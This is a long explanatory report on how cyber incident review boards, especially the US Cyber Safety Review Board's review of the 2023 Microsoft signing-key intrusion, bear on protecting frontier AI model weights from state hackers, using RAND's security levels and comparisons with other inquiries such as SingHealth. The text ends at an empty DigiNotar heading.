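# What cyber incident review boards teach about protecting AI model weights from state hackers

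## Review boards, model weights and the attackers in question

A cyber review board investigates serious computer intrusions, explains what allowed them and recommends changes. The United States had one, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which published three reviews between 2022 and 2024 before the government disbanded it in January 2025. Its best-known review concerned a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft, in which hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a secret number for issuing login tokens, to read the email of senior US officials.

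Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, have to plan for attacks by state hackers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their competitors hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a state that copied them would in effect have the model. Inquiries into intrusions elsewhere provide some of the most detailed public evidence of how state hackers defeat rich and technically able companies. It is less clear whether such inquiries also offer a way to check a lab's defences before a theft.

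### What weights are and why a copy is enough

A large AI model is stored mostly as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and combines them arithmetically with the user's text. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes when she described the theft problem to senators in April 2026 (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). That size makes exfiltration, the copying of data out of a system without permission, difficult but possible.

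Most of the expense is in making the weights rather than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Newer models have long overtaken these, but the gap between training and running costs matters more to a thief than the exact prices. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the design that the weights fit into. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and noted that a thief might infer it from the weights' structure.

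A lab cannot recall stolen model weights or rely on its safeguards to limit their use. When customers use a model through the lab's own service, the lab can screen their requests, keep logs and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. Labs also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can weaken it with further training. RAND called misuse without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible" for anyone with the weights.

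The most obvious reason for a state to steal model weights is to avoid the work and expense of developing a model. According to Toner, a thief doesn't need a world-class research team, months of work, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A state may also want the capabilities themselves. Frontier labs warn in their safety documents that their models might soon help with sophisticated offensive cyber operations, a prospect that also makes the models attractive to intelligence services. Writers at Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that the US government has an interest, separate from that of the companies, in keeping frontier capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

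A lab's training methods can also be very valuable, but some fit into a single sentence that a researcher can take to the next employer undetected. Weights are easier to defend because few people need to read them in full, and because they are so large that a lab can watch for terabytes leaving its network. This is partly why RAND chose to focus on weights.

### Distillation is a different problem

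Much of the public argument about Chinese firms "stealing" American AI concerns distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a common technique. Google, for example, uses it to turn its large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Owners object when a competitor breaks their terms of use by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies.

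On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence, issued a joint warning about industrial-scale distillation (NSA, 2026). Their advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these firms had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The firms used commercial access, including the labs' paid programming interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and premium subscriptions shared among teams. They also used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get round the labs' geographic restrictions.

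Sources disagree about how much the Chinese firms gained from distillation. The agencies called it the core of the firms' development strategy. Five months earlier, Toner had thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason that Chinese developers keep up, and pointed to their own inventiveness and to other kinds of theft. Either way, the distilling firm ends up with a different model from the one it queried. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. In an April 2026 memorandum, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly said that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The article also described foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, which is imprecise because the campaigns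 relied largely on accounts and subscriptions.

Distillation and weight theft also call for different defences, although RAND's study counted both as attacks on a model because it covered mimicry as well as copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised labs to look for suspicious patterns of use, to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share intelligence with one another. None of these measures would stop an intruder who had reached the servers where the weights are stored.

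### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's 2024 study defines the terms that most discussion of weight security needs. RAND interviewed 32 people, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attacking operations by resources and skill into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then listed 38 attack vectors and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each class against an average technology company with commonplace protection.

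The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, meaning the use of people.

Strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. If a lab has excellent software security, an attacker may still be able to steal its model weights by bribing an engineer.

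RAND used these scores and further rounds with the experts to build five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should withstand and has a benchmark set of protections. RAND generally introduced each protection at the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly carry out the attack it blocks.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples from the benchmark |
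|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
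| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 are the levels for state actors, meaning hacking or intelligence groups that work for a government or with its backing. The two levels differ as much in the priority a state gives the target as in the attackers' skill. A leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets. A lab therefore has to guess how badly a foreign government wants its model, and the guess will change as models improve. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably infeasible for OC1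 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has only defended itself against criminals may not have considered them.

RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers assigned to its level, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. RAND also warned that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so an inspector could not certify a lab as safe from a given state just by checking that it meets them.

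### What a review board does that others do not

Suppose a lab discovered that its weights had turned up on a foreign server. Several kinds of investigator might become involved, with different jobs.

Incident responders, usually the victim's employees or paid contractors, would come first. They identify the intrusion, repair the damage and get the organisation running again. A regulator might then ask whether the lab had broken a rule and what penalty it should face. An auditor might already have visited, since audits check an organisation against a stated standard whether or not anything has gone wrong. A review board would ask why the theft had been possible and what other organisations should change. It would usually do so through a no-fault review, which explains causes without assigning legal liability.

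A no-fault review can still criticize a company. The CSRB publicly criticized Microsoft's security culture (the priorities, incentives and habits that decide how security fares against other goals) as inadequate, but it could not fine the company or order it to do anything. CISA's *CSRB FAQs* (2024) describes the board as having no regulatory powers and existing to draw lessons.

The case for a separate body rests largely on conflicts of interest. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argues that response firms have to consider their clients, and that a breached company has to consider its reputation, its shareholders and its exposure to lawsuits. Much the same applies to AI labs. A lab that investigates its own breach has a strong incentive to find a narrow cause, and the firm it hires has an incentive to keep the lab as a client.

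### The US Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in a May 2021 executive order on cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2021). The order placed the board under the Secretary of Homeland Security, who was to convene it after any cyber incident serious enough for federal agencies to form a joint coordination group. The President or the Secretary could also order a review at any time. The CSRB is usually compared to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, but it lacked that board's full-time investigators and power to compel evidence.

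The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) describes a board with only an advisory role. The director of CISA would appoint up to 20 members, including at least one each from the Defense and Justice Departments, Homeland Security, CISA, the NSA and the FBI, and others from private companies. Because members would handle classified and commercially sensitive material, the Secretary exempted the board from the law that generally makes federal advisory committees meet in public. Members might have to obtain security clearances or sign non-disclosure agreements. The Secretary could renew the board every two years, so its existence depended on the executive branch.

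The board had 15 members. Going by the employers listed in CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members*, eight were serving federal officials and seven came from outside government. Robert Silvers of Homeland Security chaired it, and Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, was deputy chair. The founding group also included people from Verizon and Microsoft, according to PBS's *Homeland Security creates new cyber safety board to review hacks*. A board with these members knows how large technology companies run their systems, but some of its members work for companies it may need to examine, or for their competitors.

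The board completed three reviews:

- **Log4j (2022).** The board examined a flaw in a widely used piece of open-source software, which let attackers seize control of machines over the internet, and concluded that the flaw would be endemic.
- **Lapsus$ (2023).** As summarised in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024), hackers from this extortion group and others like it got into company after company with fairly simple techniques, such as tricking staff and getting past weak forms of multifactor authentication.
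- **Microsoft (2024).** In the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), members concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

Only the Microsoft review was about a state's intrusion into a single company. Biden's order had directed the board to begin with SolarWinds, a large Russian espionage campaign, but the department gave it Log4j instead. The Lapsus$ hackers belong no higher than OC3 on RAND's scale. The board has therefore reviewed only one case involving the attackers who matter most to frontier labs, and further evidence has to come from inquiries by other bodies.

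### Judging defences with no known failure

A method built to explain past intrusions may not be able to judge defences that nobody knows to have failed. A review board ordinarily starts from a known bad outcome and works backwards through logs, interviews and company records. If a lab has reported no theft, there may be no such trail. Its weights may still have been stolen, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place and the lab may not notice. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A body that learned only from published incidents would therefore see a skewed sample that left out the best attackers.

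During its Microsoft inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board also interviewed other large cloud providers about their controls, and it faulted Microsoft for lacking protections that those companies had. Its assessment covered firms that were not the victims, which suggests that a board can compare defences as well as explain why they failed. Still, it is easier to find that a company has a sensible control than to show that the control would hold against the same hackers.

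A lab's reviewers would need to show that the weights could stay secure through an OC4 operation, or even an OC5 one. RAND's experts disagreed on what that would take. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

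## The US board's report on the stolen Microsoft signing key

When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report on the Microsoft intrusion in March 2024, neither the board nor the company knew how the hackers had obtained the signing key. The board still judged the intrusion preventable, because several safeguards should have made the stolen key useless. It also found that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". That finding required the board to infer the company's priorities from individual errors, and the evidence for that inference is more mixed.

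### How the intrusion worked

When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the user to the mail server. The identity system signs the token with the signing key, and the mail server checks the signature, so a thief with the key can forge tokens and does not need anyone's password.

Microsoft had separate keys for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for businesses and governments. The stolen key was a consumer key created in 2016. Providers usually "rotate" signing keys, replacing them regularly so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for business accounts, but in the consumer system, designed more than 20 years earlier, staff still rotated keys by hand, and only occasionally. Microsoft planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but postponed this when it ran into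 trouble hardening the consumer system. The same year, after a major cloud outage linked to manual rotation, it stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

Even so, a consumer key should not have given access to government email. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company set up a single online address in September 2018 that listed the public halves of both kinds of key (a public half can verify signatures but not make them). Applications could then serve both kinds of customer, but they had to check that a token's key matched the type of account. Microsoft documented this requirement but did not add the check to the software library it gave developers. When its own email developers moved to the shared address in 2022, they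 assumed that the library made the check. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, would accept a token signed with a consumer key.

The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had been active since about 2000. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Investigators also linked the group to a 2011 breach of the security firm RSA, in which hackers stole secret keys used to generate login codes. The FBI and CISA told the board that the 2023 campaign, especially the hackers' knowledge of identity systems, was consistent with a highly sophisticated state group. Microsoft does not know how the group discovered that a consumer key would open business mailboxes, but suspects trial and error.

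The first known break-in took place on 15 May 2023. The board heard that the intrusion might have started earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They could have used the key and the flaw together to open almost any Exchange Online account in the world and some other Microsoft applications. Microsoft thinks they held back to avoid discovery.

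### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team noticed something odd on 15 June. The department had bought Microsoft's G5 licence, which included a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. After three years of dealing with suspicious access, the team had used this log to write its own detection rules. One rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts the next day. It had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that Friday.

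Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised someone's device. It invalidated the 2016 key on 24 June, and Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Microsoft did not realise until 26 June, ten days after the department's call, that someone outside the company was using one of its own keys to forge tokens for business accounts.

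Other victims had much less evidence. The Commerce Department did not have the G5 licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the extra logging, but this captured only later activity. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers had got in on 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed access from 6 June. The British victims also lacked the logs, and British investigators spent two days collecting phones and other devices because Microsoft's early advice had led them to suspect that the hackers were stealing tokens from the devices.

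CISA later reproduced part of the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the MailItemsAccessed log. A customer that had paid for the log and had people who could interpret it therefore had a chance of catching them. The board heard that few organisations examined the log closely.

### The unexplained theft

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had got the key, including a quantum computer that could break its encryption and an insider who had copied the key when the company made it. Its preferred explanation involved an earlier intrusion through Affirmed Networks, a 5G company it had finished buying in April 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's laptop. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the hackers captured a login token and reused it to enter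 Microsoft's corporate network. They had access between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about cloud management and identity systems.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation. It said that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a "crash dump", a snapshot of the failed program for engineers to study. According to Microsoft, a bug had let the key into the snapshot, and staff had moved the snapshot from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where the hackers could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs that would show the theft. The cloud security company Wiz praised Microsoft's openness but thought that the explanation "raises as many questions as it answers" (*Storm-0558 Update*).

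Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key and had only worked out that such a leak was technically possible. It also had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion with the one in 2023, and it could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nevertheless treated 2021 as the date of the theft when he testified to the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024, and suggested that the hackers had stored the key until they were ready to use it (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*).

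The board's word "preventable" therefore applies to the use of the key rather than its theft. Its members could name several controls that would have blocked or exposed the forged tokens, but not the one that would have kept the key safe in the first place. (A lab that lost its model weights would have no such second chance.)

### How the board worked

Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the review on 11 August 2023, a month after Microsoft disclosed the intrusion. He asked the board to examine both this case and cloud identity systems in general. The department released the report less than eight months later, on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

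Twelve board members took part. They gathered briefings and written material from 20 organisations:

- Microsoft and other cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle
- victims, including the State and Commerce Departments and Congressman Bacon's office
- US agencies such as the FBI, CISA and the NSA, and the British and Canadian cyber security centres
- security companies such as CrowdStrike, Mandiant and Wiz.

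Microsoft took part voluntarily. It gave briefings in person and online and made written submissions from November 2023. The board believed that Microsoft had answered every question as well as it could. But when the board asked about its plans to correct the crash dump story, Microsoft declined to describe its deliberations, saying that this would disclose legally privileged information.

Nothing in the report suggests that board members inspected Microsoft's systems. Much of its technical history comes from their meetings with the company. They could check parts of that account against what the victims, the FBI and CISA had seen, but only Microsoft could tell them why it had stopped rotating keys or what it had logged.

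The board also concealed the sources of many statements. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called the report a "well-earned rebuke" and said the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. It also criticized footnotes that contain only the word "anonymized". In one case, the sentence above such a footnote already names Google as the source. The blog recommended that the board publish its reasons for hiding a source, as the government does when it withholds parts of documents under freedom of information law.

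### The case against Microsoft's culture

The board gave seven grounds for its finding on security culture, the most detailed being "the cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors". If Microsoft had continued to rotate keys by hand, finished automating the job or set an alert for old keys, the 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023. If its email system had checked the type of key, the hackers could not have used the key against the State Department or any other business customer. The board inferred from these largely undisputed facts that Microsoft gave too little weight to security in its decisions.

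The halted rotation is the best evidence for that inference because Microsoft stopped it deliberately. The company understood the value of rotation well enough to automate it for business customers, yet it left the consumer system without any for about two years. Suspending a procedure linked to a major outage may have been reasonable for a few weeks, but it is harder to explain why nothing replaced it. The board published no internal emails, minutes or warnings showing what managers knew or what work they put first, so its account of their priorities is an inference from what they failed to do.

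The missing check on key types is weaker evidence. One team wrongly assumed that another team's code did the check, and such misunderstandings can happen in companies that take security very seriously.

The board also faulted Microsoft because a customer had discovered the intrusion. When committee members raised this with Smith, he replied that "that's the way it should work", since no single organisation can see everything (Miller). This is a fair point about mailboxes, because customers know best what normal use of their own looks like, but it doesn't address the loss of the key. Microsoft was best placed to recognise that a token had not come from its own identity system, and only Microsoft could have kept logs of access to the key, but it did neither. Whether that reflects bad priorities or just the state of the art depends on what comparable companies were doing.

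### The comparison with other cloud providers

The board also based its finding on what other large providers did to protect their identity systems. After Operation Aurora, Google had rebuilt its system to rely as far as possible on "stateful" tokens, which it records in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching record. Google also automated key rotation where it could and shortened the life of tokens it could not check against the database.

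Amazon Web Services gives customers separate keys for each of their users or roles. It derives narrower signing keys from these, and each signature authorises only one action. Oracle requires every customer to have its own key pair. At Microsoft, by contrast, a single key signed tokens for all consumer customers and, because of the flaw, could also sign them for business customers.

Aurora and the RSA theft had shown more than a decade earlier that state hackers were targeting login systems, and according to the board, all the other major providers had changed their designs to address the threat. This is some of the board's strongest evidence that Microsoft should have done the same, because it does not rely only on hindsight.

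The comparison has limits. The board relied on what the companies told it in meetings. Google had a special reason to act early because it was a victim of Aurora. The board also drew its list of good practices from across the industry. Each was in use at one or more major providers, but the report does not show that any provider used them all, so Microsoft may have fallen short of a standard that no single company met.

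A bigger problem is that the board compared the companies only on the controls that had failed at Microsoft. If Storm-0558 had broken into a different provider by another route, investigators might have found that Microsoft was among the companies with the right protection. The comparison shows that better defences for identity systems were practical and that competitors had chosen to build them, but not that the competitors were more secure overall.

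Microsoft had little chance to challenge this evidence. Smith told the committee he did not believe the board had shared competitors' answers with Microsoft, though he was not certain. He also said it was probably a mistake to have competitors' employees on the board. Representative Seth Magaziner replied, for the record, that those employees had played no part in the findings.

### The laptop and the uncorrected explanation

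The remaining grounds concern other incidents, Microsoft's public statements and its importance to its customers. Microsoft let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company onto its corporate network. The board said cautiously that this "raises questions" about how well Microsoft checked the companies it bought. Microsoft had told the board that it chose its checks according to the risk and terms of each deal, and Smith conceded "an inadequacy" at the hearing. But one missed laptop is weak evidence about the checks in general, and it may have had nothing to do with the 2023 intrusion, since nobody has shown that it led to the theft of the key.

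The complaint about Microsoft's public statements concerns its delay in correcting an error. In September 2023 Microsoft claimed that the key had been in a crash dump, but it soon realised that it had no evidence for this. It acknowledged the mistake to the board in November but did not tell the public. Early in the review it argued that the errors were "not material". On 5 March 2024, after several written questions from the board, it promised an update in the near future. It added a correction to its original post a week later, more than six months after the announcement.

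In its correction, Microsoft still called a leak through the debugging environment its "leading hypothesis". But as the board understood it, the company had decided that the crash dump theory was no more probable than others.

The board saw the delay as a failure of transparency with practical consequences, because customers who believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not judge their own risk. Smith told the committee that his staff had not thought customers could act on the change of theory. He said the company had updated the post four times, which was "at least one time too few".

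This criticism hardly depends on hindsight, because Microsoft knew at the time that its statement was wrong. But it is evidence about Microsoft's candour rather than its engineering, because a company could be slow to correct an embarrassing statement and still protect its keys well.

The board also cited an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service read senior staff's email and later reached source code and internal systems. A second state's success makes the first harder to dismiss as bad luck. But the Russian case lay outside the review, so the board drew a conclusion about Microsoft's governance from an incident it had not investigated. Microsoft is also an unusually attractive target. Smith (2024) counted 47 million phishing attacks on the company's own network and staff in a year in his written statement, *Microsoft’s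 work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*.

The board's last ground is that Microsoft's products support government, the economy and public health, so the board expected the highest standards from the company. This helps to explain what the board meant by "inadequate", because a culture might be acceptable at an ordinary software company but not at Microsoft. Microsoft's importance is a reason to judge it strictly, but isn't evidence of what its culture was like.

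### Microsoft's answer

In April 2024 Microsoft recognised a "need to adopt a new culture of engineering security in our own networks", SC Media reported. Two months later Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report and wrote that he and chief executive Satya Nadella had embraced its criticism of the company's culture.

The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) described Smith as accepting responsibility at times under questioning while deflecting criticism. His sharpest disagreement with the board was over a 2002 email in which Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, told staff to choose security over new features. The board concluded that the company had "drifted away from this ethos". Smith denied this. He thought Microsoft had hired so many security experts that other employees came to believe they could leave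 security to them.

Smith's own explanation was cultural. He denied that Microsoft had stopped caring about security, but described habits that let most employees treat it as someone else's job. His general acceptance of the report is less informative, because Microsoft depends on the trust of governments and large companies and had little to gain from a public fight with a federal board.

### The problem of hindsight

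After any serious failure, investigators can trace a series of mistakes that each look avoidable, and the Microsoft intrusion looked easier once people knew how the attackers got in. The board recorded that the flaw in Microsoft's token checks was previously unknown and that the FBI and CISA rated the attackers highly. At the hearing, however, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, called the intrusion unsophisticated and said it had relied on basic, well-known vulnerabilities.

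Accident investigators have debated for years whether they can draw conclusions about culture from accidents. In *Investigating safety culture*, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch tells its investigators that a bad outcome is not always evidence of a poor safety culture, and warns them against subjectivity. Investigators risk arguing in a circle if they infer a bad culture from an accident and then use that culture to explain it.

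Strauch (2015), in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, observed that safety culture had received a lot of attention since the Chernobyl disaster but that few studies had established its effects. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, saw little evidence that safety culture assessments predict how accident-prone an organisation is. In the type they studied, which rates organisations on a ladder, higher ratings went with worse safety outcomes. If the same is true of computer security, a reviewer who judged a company's culture to be good would learn little about whether hackers could get in.

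*Studying organisational cultures and their effects on safety* (2006) makes a case for using inquiries in this way. It argues that major accident inquiries collect much material that can reveal how an organisation really works, and uses the investigation of the Columbia space shuttle disaster as an example. The method depends on having that material. RAIB's investigators look for signs of culture in interviews, internal audits, staff briefings and the tone of company documents. The Cyber Safety Review Board may have seen such evidence, but it published very little of it. It wrote that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", but gave no figures for what the company had spent or turned down.

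The board accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable and based its main argument on all of them together. But the halted key rotation, the unfinished automation and the missing alert all belong to one old consumer login system, while Microsoft's newer business system rotated keys automatically. These three failings are as consistent with neglect of one system in a huge company as with poor priorities throughout it. Rob Joyce, who represented the NSA on the board, put the finding more narrowly in his own summary, *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024). He gave as a root cause the operational and strategic decisions that had lowered the priority of security.

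Some evidence of a wider problem came from outside the review. On the morning of the hearing, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had ignored an employee's warnings about a different flaw, which Russian hackers later exploited. Magaziner told the committee that, according to a former employee quoted in the article, product managers were promoted for releasing new features, not for fixing security bugs. Smith said he had not read the article yet. If the account is accurate, it shows how incentives could lead to the kind of decisions the board criticised, a link that the board's own report does not make.

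The board's finding is not based on hindsight alone, because Microsoft's failures would count against it even if nobody had stolen the key. Microsoft stopped using a known protection without replacing it, responded less well than its competitors to the same early warnings, and left a false explanation in place after learning that it was false. These failures are strong evidence that Microsoft managed the security of its login systems badly and was not open enough about the consequences. It is plausible that its whole culture needed an overhaul, but much of the evidence for that would have had to come from inside the company.

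### The 25 recommendations

The board made 25 recommendations. Some have several addressees, and the table lists each one under the main one.

| Addressee | Number | What the board asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4 | A public plan for security reform with dates; fewer new features until security improves; leaders who answer for customers' security; security logs at no extra charge |
| Cloud providers in general | 12 | Stronger identity systems, better logs, prompt reports of state intrusions, quick correction of errors and clearer warnings to victims |
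| FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services | 4 | Fresh checks of older approvals, a technical advisory group, special reviews in serious cases and stricter rules on logs |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2 | Security controls that cover cloud identity systems and keep up with new threats |
| CISA | 1 | A yearly check of which practices the major providers follow, with published results |
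| Standards bodies | 1 | Login standards designed to withstand state attackers |
| Large companies | 1 | Checks for hackers in the companies they buy |

Smith counted 16 recommendations that applied to Microsoft, four directed to it specifically and 12 to all cloud providers. Two of the four also concern other providers. His count seems to exclude the recommendation on acquisitions, even though Microsoft's experience with the laptop prompted it.

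The most technical recommendation sets out eight ways to limit the damage from a stolen key. Providers should rotate keys automatically and often, such as monthly, and store them in isolated systems. They should also give customers separate keys and record the tokens they issue. They could hide proprietary data in genuine tokens, so that a forged token without that data raises an alarm. The board thought each of the eight would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this intrusion.

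Other recommendations address gaps in what investigators could find out. Providers should log all access to signing keys and keep those logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. They should also give customers free records of access to their data and keep those records for at least six months. After an intrusion, providers should be open about what they do not know as well as what they do. The board also proposed an urgent phone alert for victims of serious attacks, because some people had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon was suspicious of the email telling him to change his password and avoided the link in it.

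Two of the proposals would have outsiders examine providers without waiting for another review like the one of Microsoft. Under the first, CISA would ask the major providers each year which security practices they had adopted and name any company that refused to answer. Under the second, FedRAMP could call in federal security experts for special reviews of the most important services, and their advice would affect whether a service kept its approval.

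To change Microsoft's culture, the board asked its chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with specific timelines and to hold managers at every level responsible for carrying it out. An outside expert with access can check whether a company rotates its keys every month or charges for its logs, but the board did not propose a comparable test of whether its culture has changed.

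## Other inquiries into intrusions and leaks

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion happened because the company had put other goals ahead of security. If organisations often lose valuable secrets this way, other investigators should have found the same problem. Four earlier inquiries are the closest comparisons. A committee appointed by Singapore's government investigated the theft of patient records from SingHealth, a group of public hospitals and clinics. The Dutch Safety Board investigated the hacking of DigiNotar, a company whose digital certificates the Dutch government relied on. In the United States, a presidential panel studied security at the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the CIA studied the theft of its own hacking tools.

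Only the CIA's inquiry was internal. Outside intruders broke into SingHealth and DigiNotar, but the CIA concluded that an employee had taken its tools. The panel on the weapons laboratories dealt with suspected Chinese espionage whose source and extent nobody had established.

### SingHealth

Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, hackers copied the personal details of almost 1.5 million SingHealth patients, along with the medication records of about 159,000 of them. They repeatedly looked up the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. The government told the public on 20 July and convened a committee of inquiry within four days, according to SCL's *Singapore's worst cyber attack*. A retired judge chaired it. MDDI's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack on Singapore Health* (2019) names the other members: the chairman of a security company, a healthcare executive and a trade union official.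 (MDDI is Singapore's digital ministry.)

The committee heard 37 witnesses over 22 days, mostly in public. Its published report leaves out the network's design, the technical flaws the hackers exploited and the hackers' identity, as the minister explained in MDDI's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). The government knows who the hackers were but declined to name them. It said they belonged to a class of skilled and persistent attackers who are "typically state-linked".

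The committee was independent of SingHealth and of IHiS, the company that ran SingHealth's computers, but less independent of the government. A minister appointed it, and some of its investigators came from the national Cyber Security Agency, which had helped IHiS deal with the attack.

According to the committee's summary, which barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces, the hackers got in around August 2017, probably by phishing, and lay low for several months. They then moved on to the servers that stood between staff computers and the patient database. These servers had an open connection to the database that nobody needed. Administrators were supposed to log in with two factors, but IHiS had left open other routes that required only one.

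IHiS's administrators noticed the intruders before the theft of patient records began. They saw unauthorised logins and failed attempts to reach the database on 11 June 2018, and more on 12, 13 and 26 June. The hackers obtained working credentials on 26 June and began copying records the next day. On 4 July an administrator spotted strange queries, and colleagues helped to stop them. IHiS's senior managers heard about the intrusion on 9 July, four weeks after the first signs.

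The delay had several causes. The administrators had no framework for reporting incidents and didn't recognise the pattern of an advanced attack. The manager responsible for incident response held off reporting because he expected that he and his team would face more pressure once management knew. Some evidence suggested that staff also feared looking bad if they raised a false alarm. SingHealth's security officer did not understand what he had been told and left that manager to decide whether to report.

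In early 2017, a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, had already found weak administrator passwords and poor separation of critical servers. IHiS mismanaged the repairs, and several of the weaknesses were still there when the hackers arrived. The committee concluded that the attackers were "stealthy but not silent" and that their success was not inevitable.

This is better evidence about behaviour than the US board published on Microsoft, because the committee could report why a particular person had kept quiet. But the committee mainly complained that staff lacked training and that the people who should have raised the alarm had personal reasons to wait, not that IHiS preferred new features to security.

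### DigiNotar

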